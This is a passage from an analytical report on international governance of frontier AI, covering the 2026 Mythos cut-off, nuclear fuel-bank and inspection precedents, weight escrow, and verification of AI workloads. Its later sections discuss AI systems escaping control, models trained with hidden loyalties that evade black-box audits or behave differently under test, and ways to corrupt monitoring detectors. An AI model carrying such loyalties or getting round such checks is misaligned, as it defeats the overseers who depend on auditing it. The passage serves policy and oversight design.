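The order cut off close allies along with everyone else. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had lost access to Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries, who were using Anthropic's models to protect their networks.

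The European Commission said that measures against AI risks "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). French President Macron warned that France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. The widely repeated claim that Britain had "zero chance" came from a single unnamed source in the Telegraph, cited in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

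Three diplomats told Reuters that G7 leaders had discussed a scheme to exempt a few trusted partners (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the words "trusted partners". But the organisations that got Mythos 5 back at that point were American. Before the order, Anthropic had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). On 30 June the company was still working with Washington on access for its international partners.

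Several European politicians called for more European computing capacity and AI models, while the EU negotiated with the White House for access. Brookings notes that the EU also joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, in late June. Europe was angry but did not break early with its supplier, probably because it had no comparable alternative.

Allied protests seem to have mattered less than Anthropic's concessions and the harm to the United States. Because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, the order also hurt American companies and cyber defenders, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift it within two days. With reliable nationality checks, Washington could have cut off only foreigners and kept the order in place for much longer. A joint project could get the same protection by serving all members from the same machines,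 through accounts that do not record nationality. But the host could still keep a private copy of the model, and the project would find it harder to block a member that was misusing the model.

### A right without a supplier

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has promised access to a dangerous technology since 1970. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a state does not spread or acquire nuclear weapons. All parties also agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to help others must do so, with due consideration for developing regions.

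The article specifies no supplier, quantity, price or date, so each exporting country decides for itself what to sell. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters then began to coordinate limits on sensitive technology such as enrichment plants. They had a good reason, but the limits also applied to states that had kept the treaty. In 2008 the exporters made an exception that allowed nuclear trade with India, which has never joined the treaty. Non-members can end up with better access than some members if suppliers want good relations with them.

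Iran tried to secure its supply of nuclear fuel by buying part of the supplier. After Sweden withdrew, France, Italy, Spain and Belgium owned Eurodif, a company with a uranium-enrichment plant in France. In 1975 Iran took 40% of a joint company with France that held 25% of Eurodif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10%. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant and expected to buy a tenth of its output.

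Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif, though it was the first to back out. After the 1979 revolution, its new government cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. When it later wanted fuel, France refused. The two governments settled the financial dispute only in 1991. Iran recovered its money and kept its shares but got no uranium. Iranian officials have since used Eurodif to argue that their country must enrich uranium at home.

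Eurodif shows the same weakness in Bostrom's plan for selling shares in AGI companies to foreign governments. Iran's shares were real property and France eventually repaid Iran's loan, but neither the shares nor the repayment kept a reactor supplied. France, however, had made the deal with a friendly monarch and later faced a hostile revolutionary government. An AI project would likewise want some way to stop serving a member whose new rulers planned to attack their neighbours, and every guarantee of access makes that harder.

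### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA later created a fuel bank for states whose suppliers fail to deliver. Its board approved the plan in 2010, and the bank opened in 2017 at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. By the end of 2019 it held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett.

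The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan only hosts it. A state can buy from the bank if it meets conditions that the board fixed in advance:

- its supply to a power plant has been disrupted, and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government
- the IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and no safeguards problem concerning it is before the board
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force

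The state pays the market price, which lets the bank replace its stock. The IAEA's director general applies the conditions, so the state does not need to win a new vote during a crisis. The state may use the uranium only as power-plant fuel, and cannot enrich it further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

No state is known to have drawn on the bank. Supporters can argue that suppliers have less reason to cut anyone off when a substitute exists, but the ordinary market has also worked well enough that few states needed help. The bank also has limits. It holds a uranium compound, which a factory must still turn into fuel for a particular type of reactor. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA had to arrange transit through Russia and China. A state with an open safeguards dispute does not qualify, even though it may be the most likely to lose its supplier.

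### Why uranium keeps and models go out of date

Uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a reactor, has a half-life of 700 million years. Containers of stored fuel need care, but a reactor designed in 1990 can use fuel enriched in 2019 as well as newly enriched fuel. It will still need the same fuel if a neighbouring state builds a better reactor.

A stored model's files do not decay, but its value depends on what models others have. A cyber defender's model that finds nine in ten of the flaws attackers can find today may find a much smaller share of those they can find next year. If training budgets keep growing 2.4 times a year and algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient, a frontier training run a year from now will be equivalent to about seven of today's, and one two years from now to about 50. These trends may not continue, but they suggest how soon a reserve that nobody updates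 would fall behind.

A stored copy also does not include later repairs. A copy sealed in May would have lacked the filter that Anthropic trained in June, so it would still have had the weakness Amazon found. The custodian would therefore need new models and safeguards regularly. The easiest way for a host to weaken the guarantee would be to stop sending them, which is less conspicuous than cutting off a service. To prevent this, the treaty could forbid anyone, including the host's own army and spies, from using a model before the custodian has received a working copy.

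An old model is still useful when access to a newer one is cut off. Users who lost access to Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. Brookings recommends that middle powers keep models with published weights as a similar fallback.

Uranium is also safer to hand over than model weights. The bank's stock is not enriched enough for a bomb, and its owner can release one load and keep the rest. Anyone who receives a copy of the weights has the whole model and can make as many more copies as they like.

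### Where the weights are kept

Under an *escrow* arrangement, an independent custodian would hold an encrypted copy of the model's weights outside the host country and release it to a member that met set conditions. This protects against a long cut-off, or against a host that leaves the project and takes the machines. It does not help in the first hours, because the member must load the model onto suitable chips and test it. The stored copy would also attract thieves. Splitting the decryption key among several countries makes theft or a secret release harder, but it may let a few of them block a legitimate request.

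A member would be better protected if the model already ran on its own soil, because its hospitals could keep using it even if the host cut every cable. But if the project's engineers can switch off the site remotely, the member has little more protection than it would with a service in Virginia. Without a remote switch, though, the engineers would have no quick way to stop a government that uses the model to attack its neighbours or spy on its opposition.

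Safeguards would be hard to maintain at such a site. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a government with Fable 5's weights would have most of what it needed to run a version without the safeguards. Many of them are separate filters that it could leave out. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to detect misuse. A government would have good reason to refuse this for its own ministries, but then nobody outside could see how it used the model. Sealed hardware that runs the model without revealing the weights could reduce the risk, as long as the host government's experts could not open it.

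More copies also increase the risk of theft. If each site had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in any year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft over five years would be about 10% with one site, 26% with three and 64% with ten. The risks may not be independent, since one good attack might work at every site. Still, the added risk is a reason to prefer a few regional centres to a copy in every capital. Stauffacher recommends regional computing centres under shared governance for poorer countries, and these could also hold the project's copies. Their members would still depend on a host, but having several centres would make it harder for one government to cut everyone off.

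Local copies would also need firm legal protection. Rozenshtein notes that sending weights abroad is the clearest case for export controls, since the weights are the technology itself. Lutnick's letter covered re-exports and transfers within a country, so the US government could use similar wording to claim authority over a copy already in Lyon. An American-led project would need Congress to pass a law authorising the deposits, because a minister can withdraw a licence.

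### Reserving compute

A government that holds a model's weights but has no chips cannot run the model. Members could ask the project to set aside a fixed share of its computing power for each of them. This would protect a small member from losing service when demand is high or when the host needs the machines during a crisis. It would protect the member from a hostile host only if the reserved machines were in another country.

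The reservation should include maintenance, spare parts and replacement chips, because the hardware wears out within a few years. It should also specify what the member may do with the machines. Computing power set aside for hospitals could be used to run cyberattacks or train a banned model, so the project would want to monitor it. Limiting the reserve to running approved models would lower that risk, and the member would still have the service it was promised. But idle machines are expensive, so members would probably want to lend them out between emergencies. The treaty should therefore specify how many hours a borrower has to return them.

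### Deciding when to release a copy

The fuel bank's most useful lesson for AI is that members should settle the release conditions before anyone needs them. Their details matter a great deal, as different triggers would have produced different results in June 2026:

| Condition for releasing the stored copy | Result in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The member has had no service for 7 days | Release on 19 June |
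| The member has had no service for 30 days | No release, since Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| Another member has the service and this one does not | Release of Mythos 5 once American organisations regained it after 26 June |
| A neutral panel finds that the cut-off was unjustified | Depends on how fast the panel works |

The seven-day rule would have spread the weights while Washington and Anthropic were still arguing about whether the safeguards worked. If Washington had been right, the rule would have put a dangerous model in more hands. Equal treatment is a better test, because a real safety recall should apply to the host too. But the host could pretend to shut the model down for everyone while its own agencies kept using it, so inspectors would need to check.

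Members could also set different access rules for old and new models. After a few days without service, a member would automatically receive the last version whose safety nobody disputed, but it would get the newest one only after a panel had ruled. Under such a rule, Fable 5's users could have continued with Opus 4.8 in June, as they did. The conditions should also exclude any member that has attacked others or tampered with the safeguards, and someone other than the host should decide whether it has.

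### Limits on cutting off a member

A reserve is a last resort, so the treaty should also restrict cut-offs. A modest nuclear precedent is the British proposal that the IAEA's board approved in 2011, under which a supplier's government would promise not to interrupt enrichment contracts for political reasons, provided that the buyer met its non-proliferation obligations.

An AI treaty could require the host to give reasons and evidence, and to wait a fixed time, before cutting off a member. Quarrels over tariffs, borders or votes in the project would not count as reasons. But a member planning an attack could use the waiting period to carry it out, or to copy whatever it could reach. The host should therefore be able to suspend access at once in an emergency, but only for a few days. After that, access would resume unless the members other than the host and the accused voted to continue the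 suspension. Hospitals, water systems and power grids could keep using an older model throughout.

The rule should also cover informal pressure. Wingrove and Metz report that in the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government because the administration asked it to. A treaty that banned only formal export orders would not have covered that request. A safer treaty would guarantee each member a level of service and treat any unexplained drop below it as a cut-off, whoever caused it.

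## Inspection without exposing national secrets

Inspectors who check that a host has switched off a model, or that a state has stayed within a training cap, may also learn where a strike would do the most damage or how to copy the model.

### Why both sides can want a deal and still fail

Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the inspecting state may prefer to use the information to attack or outbuild the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the *transparency–security trade-off* and argues that it has prevented many arms agreements that would have left both sides better off.

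In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. The first state will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt. S is the two states' combined savings from the deal. G is how much more a state gets from cheating successfully than from being punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward a cheating state risks losing, since the deal ends if its arming either succeeds or is detected.

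With invented values of δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, monitoring must detect at least 31% of attempts if λ is 0.2, and at least 91% if λ is 0.4. Openness also has a ceiling, above which the inspecting state would gain more from attacking than from keeping its word. If that ceiling were 80%, only the first deal could work, although both states would still prefer the second to an arms race.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could allow more inspection. This assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which may not be true of software.

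Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had both hidden the programmes and protected his life. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The United States took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war without this trade-off between transparency and security. That is open to doubt, since the United States had made Saddam's removal its official policy in 1998.

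The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed opening only one production plant on each side. A sensor at each plant would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some violations might go undetected.

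### How nuclear inspectors count material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. IAEA inspectors check the declaration by weighing material, taking samples, sealing containers and installing cameras. They aim to notice if a *significant quantity* goes missing, such as 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. For material that could go almost straight into a weapon, they try to notice within a month.

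Inspectors can learn little from this method about sites that a state has not declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret programme, partly at a complex they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. It requires states to report on uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research. It also lets inspectors visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site.

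The protocol allows *managed access*, under which a state may shield unrelated secrets while showing that it complies. Brazil, which has not signed the protocol, put screens around its centrifuges at Resende in 2004 to protect their design. The IAEA accepted a partial view after months of argument. States can also reject individual inspectors. This right is meant to keep out spies, but it can also weaken inspections, as when Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in 2023.

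### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the request | Last chance for the 41-member Executive Council to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority |
| 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | Latest time for notifying the accused state |
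| 12 hours after arrival | The state must be recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 108 hours after arrival | The state must have let the team inside the perimeter |
| 84 hours after the inspection starts | The team must finish, unless the state agrees to more time |

The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. It may open a random selection of rooms instead of all of them. If it keeps a room closed, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. It may also refuse an observer from the accusing country.

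No state has requested a challenge inspection. Even when Western governments accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons, they relied on special fact-finding missions instead. An accuser that finds nothing loses credibility and invites a demand for inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody has tested the procedure against a state determined to deceive.

The deadlines for chemical weapons inspections would not suit AI. Inspectors can wait four and a half days because chemical agents can leave traces on walls and in soil for weeks, but a data centre's operator can delete its logs in seconds. An AI treaty would therefore need evidence to be stored beyond the operator's control before anyone makes an accusation.

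### The charge of unequal treatment

Non-nuclear states have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only them to accept inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian plants to offer the IAEA and keep their military sites closed. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan also worried that inspectors would carry industrial secrets to competitors. President Johnson answered in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants as well.

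Defenders of the system reply that inspectors look for material diverted to bombs, and that a state with a legal arsenal has little need to divert any. They add that the IAEA's budget is better spent elsewhere, and that inspections reassure non-nuclear neighbours about one another. This explains why inspecting France would uncover little cheating, but the argument rests on the premise that France is allowed to have nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided the problem by banning the weapons for all its members, so the United States and Russia had to destroy their stocks under inspection. An AI regime that exempted its leading members' military data centres would revive the complaint about unequal treatment made against nuclear inspections.

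### What AI inspectors would need to know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide the task into four checks:

- whether declared work is what the operator claims
- whether that work follows the rules
- whether a declared data centre has done anything else
- whether the state has undeclared data centres

A cheat has to beat only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as the weakest of them.

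Inspectors would need to know how many chips a state has, where they are, whether they are training models or running them, and on what scale. States would want to hide their model weights, code, training data, users' messages and military activities. The number and location of chips are less sensitive than weights, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a state that relied on sabotage to deter its rivals could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

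The difficulty of inspecting without exposing secrets depends heavily on the treaty's limit on training runs. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would use 0.4% of a month's capacity in a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and a monitor with a 1% margin of error could miss it. A run of 10^27 operations, the limit in the American-led coalition, would occupy the same data centre for four months. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work on that larger scale, using thousands of chips for several months. The stricter limit would require inspectors to look much more closely at what states want to hide.

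Rules about what a model can do are even harder to verify. MIRI notes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so inspectors could correctly identify a model and still not know how dangerous it is.

### How ready the tools are

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers with spot checks | Who owns the chips and where they are | Needs little new technology, but older chips are hard to trace |
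| Power sensors | Whether a chip's activity matches its declared work | Tested on a single chip |
| Network taps | Whether the operator tells the truth about data that left the site | Designed but not built |
| Proofs of training | Whether a model came from the declared training run | Needs research |
| Security features inside chips | A signed record of what the chip did | On the market in basic form, probably breakable |
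| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about violations | Usable now, with uncertain results |

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a power sensor to measure the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran a small model. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In continuous use, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 270,000 false alarms a day, so a real system would need a far lower false alarm rate.

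An operator could also corrupt the detector from the start by secretly training a model while inspectors record the permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Network taps could guard against deleted logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each piece of traffic, the tap computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal what they contain. The inspector keeps the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without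 showing them to the inspector. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The operator could monitor the inspector's line to make sure it carried only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Taps at the edge of the site would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but they would not directly prevent the work.

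Inspectors could check the work by repeating parts of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, describes data centres that log their chips' activities. A verifier reruns some of the declared work in a facility that all parties trust, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Other researchers have proposed that developers save snapshots of a model during training so that a verifier can replay the steps between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such proofs as still requiring research. A *zero-knowledge proof* would reveal only that a claim about the computation is true, but producing one for a large training run would take far more computing than the run itself.

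Security features inside the chips could give the clearest view, and Nvidia already sells chips that can attest to the software they run. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would resist a determined state. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Checks that rely on people are available sooner. Large AI projects employ hundreds of people, and Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. An agreement could require many of a project's staff to visit an inspector's office regularly, for meetings of equal length, so that their employer could not tell who had reported something. A small, loyal team could still keep a secret, and fewer people would be able to report it if AI systems did more of the engineering.

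*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could probably verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A treaty signed today would have to rely more on on-site inspections. Scher and colleagues accept this and would first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, then rely on tamper-resistant technology later. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

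### A data centre with a secret hall

Suppose a member of the limits agreement has a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. Hospitals and companies use 8,000 of them, and the defence ministry uses the other 2,000 in a separate, classified hall. Those 2,000 chips could complete a banned training run in about six days, so inspectors cannot ignore them.

The inspectors would begin by counting the chips in both halls and checking a sample of serial numbers. The ministry could cover its screens and labels beforehand, as the chemical convention allows. In the civilian hall, the team could compare the activity register with sensor readings and have samples of the work rerun.

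In the classified hall, inspectors could check what the machines are able to do rather than what they are running. Chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly. If the ministry wired its chips in groups of 16, with only slow links between groups, one group would need about two years to complete a banned training run, though it could still run many existing models. Inspectors could examine the cables and seal the network equipment without opening any files. This safeguard would weaken as developers got better at training over slow connections.

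Weapons simulations might need the fast links that this arrangement removes. Baker and colleagues suggest running them on ordinary processors, or having someone analyse the code to confirm that it is not AI. The ministry would probably prefer to buy more processors, because code analysis would mean showing someone its code.

Power readings could also reveal sensitive activity, such as unusually heavy use on the nights before a military operation. The sensors could keep their readings on site and report, after a delay, only whether the hall had exceeded a limit. If they reported a violation, the inspectors could ask for an explanation, then for a closer inspection or a temporary pause. The ministry could send the disputed records to a sealed computing cluster that would return only a yes or a no. The inspectors would run the machines, while the ministry controlled what left the building.

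If the ministry refused all of this, the other members would have to count 2,000 chips as unverified. A government could avoid inspection of its classified work by running it on no more than 16 H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored sites.

### Neutral inspectors or rivals

The draft by Scher and colleagues supports separate verification by the United States and China, because each wants to satisfy itself that the other is complying. There is precedent for this in bilateral arms control. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in arms-control agreements. The parties inspected each other directly under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, compared with 53% of those in multilateral agreements. These figures cover what states agreed to, and don't measure which inspectors detected more violations.

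Rivals that inspect each other have a strong motive to be thorough, but also to spy. A neutral agency could in principle remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy by reporting only whether a state complied. But Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides must trust the agency to report what it finds and to keep everything else secret. Even a neutral agency can be used for spying, as when the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq.

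Small states have more at stake in this choice than the superpowers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to catch Chinese violations and on China to catch American ones. That works only while the two remain rivals, and it does not help a small state when American and Chinese inspectors want to enter its own data centres.

Argentina and Brazil, which both once had secretive nuclear programmes, founded a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear plants. The IAEA inspects both countries as well. In an AI agreement, the United States and China could similarly inspect each other while a neutral agency inspected every member. A smaller member could ask to admit only the agency to its data centres, and to have the right to reject individual inspectors but not the inspection itself. The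 two powers would probably insist on seeing the largest sites for themselves. Their inspectors could join the agency's team at those sites, while the agency held the data and passed on only its findings.

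## Preventing people or AI systems from seizing power through the project

Inspectors can find out what a data centre is running without learning whom the finished model will obey. A joint project could declare every training run, account for every chip and still give somebody the means to take over a country. That could happen in four ways:

- The government that hosts the machines sends in troops and uses the AI for itself.
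- The project's leaders, or the company that builds the model for them, use it against the member states.
- The leader of a member state uses the project's AI against people at home.
- The AI systems pursue goals that nobody meant them to have and escape control.

A treaty between governments can easily neglect repression at home, because the government responsible would be one of the parties. The other members still have reason to care, since they would have helped supply the tools, and a leader who no longer needs his own citizens' consent is unlikely to worry much about complaints from abroad.

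### Coups that need few people

Taking over a country has usually required many people to cooperate, or at least stand aside. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. A special-forces commander later testified that Yoon ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he did not do so. Parliament voted to cancel the decree less than three hours after Yoon declared it. South Korea is one of the nine founders in Forethought's plan for an American-led coalition, so people drafting a treaty cannot assume that a democratic member will never face such an attempt.

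In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let someone seize power without needing so many willing people. If AI systems take over the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and those systems obey whoever heads the institution, no one is left to refuse an order. Someone could also give the systems a *hidden loyalty*, so that they appear to serve everyone but actually serve one person or government. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that can plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers better than its opponents could.

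A coup carried out by AI systems that follow orders seems unlikely soon, because armies and ministries still consist mostly of people. Exclusive access to frontier models is a more immediate concern, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos showed. A joint project would create such access by design, because its members would promise not to train frontier models anywhere else.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules against helping with a coup, check models for hidden loyalties, protect them from tampering, and share the strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commands enough of it to seize power. They also want governments to avoid concentrating AI development in one project unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks, and they want any such project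 to be designed from the start to withstand a coup.

The company that builds the model needs as much scrutiny as the governments. Forethought warns that an AGI built by a private company might obey its chief executive, who could outwit the board, make a deal with the board and the largest shareholders, or ignore them all once the system was powerful enough. In the coalition, the company would be a contractor under a board of states, but its staff would still work with the model every day.

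Each of the main safeguards helps with some of the four threats and does little about others:

| Safeguard | Host takes the machines | Project leaders turn on members | Member's leader uses AI at home | AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on loyalty to one person or country | Weak, since the host can retrain the model | Good against open orders, poor against hidden loyalties | Partial, and depends on how the ban defines abuse | Fails if the model does not follow its rules |
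| Divided weights | Protects only models not yet in use | Stops a few people from opening a stored model | None once the member has the service | Little effect on a running model |
| Kill switches | Work until the host removes them | Work if the plotters do not control them | Can stop the abuse, along with useful services | Reach only known machines |
| Data centres in several states | Leave the others with some machines | Help if no headquarters controls every site | Little, and may give the leader a site of his own | Create more sites to guard |
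| Separate auditors | Early warning | Strong, if they see the training records | Only if they can see how members use the AI | May notice warning signs |
| Outside evaluators | Little | May miss a hidden loyalty | Little | Good before release, unless the model behaves differently under test |

### Finding hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that researchers can already train hidden loyalties into open-weight models in experiments. These loyalties escape *black-box* audits, in which the examiner questions the model without looking inside it. The paper also describes a publicly available frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That falls far short of plotting a coup, but it suggests that a widely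 used model can favour one person without its users knowing.

A smaller member that receives only the finished service can test the model only by querying it, so it is in the worst position to find a hidden loyalty. It would need its own specialists, or others it trusts, with access to the training data, the records of who changed what, and the model's internal workings.

Auditors do have some advantages in looking for hidden loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that every hidden loyalty has a beneficiary and the list of plausible beneficiaries is short. The list has about 25 high-priority names, such as senior officials in powerful states and heads of AI companies, and grows to between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training systems. Auditors can test a model in realistic situations where each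 of these people would gain from its misbehaviour. A joint project would add the leaders and senior officials of its member states, but the list would still be manageable.

Models from rival companies can also check one another, since a plotter who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted the others. If three companies' models work on the same problem and one gives suspiciously different advice, that model's owners have reason to investigate. This check disappears if one developer pulls far ahead of the rest, which the author thinks is more likely than not, or if a treaty gives one project a monopoly.

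### What a model specification can forbid

A model trained under the loyalty ban in Forethought's draft treaty ought to refuse if the project's director asked it to prepare an attack on Canada's power grid. The ban partly replaces the check once provided by soldiers or engineers who would have refused such a request.

Training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power works only if it applies to the versions that insiders use. According to an essay on LessWrong, senior staff at AI companies can often get access to models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Researchers need such versions for some tests. The project could require two people from different countries to approve each session, and could keep the records where the director cannot delete them.

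Forethought expects the governing board to make the final decision whenever the specification is unclear or needs changing, so a group that controlled the board could rewrite the ban on personal or national loyalty without violating it. Members could guard against this by requiring every founder's consent to weaken the ban, while letting an ordinary supermajority change the rest of the specification. Requiring unanimity usually slows decisions, but few members would want the ban to be weakened quickly.

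Abuse by a government against its own people is harder to define. Suppose an interior minister asks the project's AI for a list of people who organised a protest, under a law that parliament passed the week before. Complying would not show loyalty to one country if the AI would do the same for every member. A rule that the AI must obey local law would not protect the protesters. A rule based on the project's own idea of human rights would protect them better, but it would let foreign governments decide what a member's police may do, the kind of interference that sovereignty guarantees are meant to prevent.

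A short list of forbidden uses would intrude less. The AI could refuse to help cancel an election, hunt down opposition politicians, or replace an army's chain of command with systems controlled by one office. Governments with decent intentions could accept these limits without giving up control over the rest of their criminal law. The draft treaty includes a promise not to use AI to persecute people at home, but lists it among the benefits for outside countries in good standing. A persecuted citizen of a member state would therefore have to rely on a foreign government to complain.

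### Six keys out of nine

Under Forethought's plan, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted weights and, "if technically feasible", two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The draft treaty text leaves out both the divided weights and the kill switches, so founders that want either would have to add it.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret into pieces. The project could encrypt the weights with one key and use this method to split the key into nine pieces, one for each founder. Any six pieces would rebuild the key, but five would reveal nothing about it, so any four founders could block decryption by withholding theirs.

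This gives some of the allies power over decryption. The United States could not decrypt a stored model alone, and even all five members of the Five Eyes alliance would be one piece short. The other four founders (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) could block decryption if they all refused. Six of the eight allies could also decrypt the model without US consent, but they would then need to run it on machines outside the United States.

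Splitting the key also makes theft harder. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of stealing each piece (an invented figure), the chance of getting at least six would be about 1 in 15,600, compared with 1 in 10 if a single site held the whole key. A more ordinary problem is that founders could lose their pieces in fires or through carelessness. If three did, all six remaining pieces would be needed, so each of the other founders would have a veto.

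All of this protects a model only in storage, because a computer needs decrypted weights to run it. Suppose six founders agree in March to decrypt a model and run it in Virginia, and in June American troops take over the site. The other eight founders can refuse to decrypt the next model, but they cannot take back the one already running there, because the United States no longer needs their keys to use it, whatever the treaty requires.

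The gap opens even earlier, during training, because chips must change the weights at every step. The training site therefore holds a usable copy before anyone can divide it. The keys protect a newly trained model only if the site deletes its copy and the other founders can confirm the deletion. This is difficult to confirm because a host planning a seizure could keep another copy, which would take up little space and look the same as the original.

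Sealed chips that never reveal the weights would narrow this gap if they could withstand a government with months to work on them. The project could also split a model between two countries, with half its layers in Virginia and half in Rotterdam, so that neither host could run it alone. Answers would be slow, because data would have to cross the Atlantic and back for every word or part of a word, which takes nearly a tenth of a second. Either host could also stop the service for everyone by cutting the connection, and training a model this way would be much harder than using it.

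### Machines in several countries

If the eight allies shared their half of the project's computing power equally, each would host a little over 6% of the total. This resembles the 1946 idea of spreading nuclear plants among countries. But if the United States seized the half it hosts, it would control as much computing power as all its former partners combined, while theirs would be split among eight governments.

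The partners' machines would be useful only if the partners had a working model to run on them. Whenever a site in Virginia received usable weights, sites in at least two other countries could receive them at the same time. A seizure would then be less tempting because it would no longer give the host exclusive access. However, the extra copies would not stop a leader whose country held one from using it domestically, and they would give thieves more targets.

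Spreading the sites across several countries also limits the project's own director, since police and courts in those countries could act against a plot. But if staff at headquarters can change or shut down every site remotely, a few administrators could bypass those governments. Each site therefore needs local staff who can refuse a central command, even though this slows repairs and updates.

### One finger on the switch, or several

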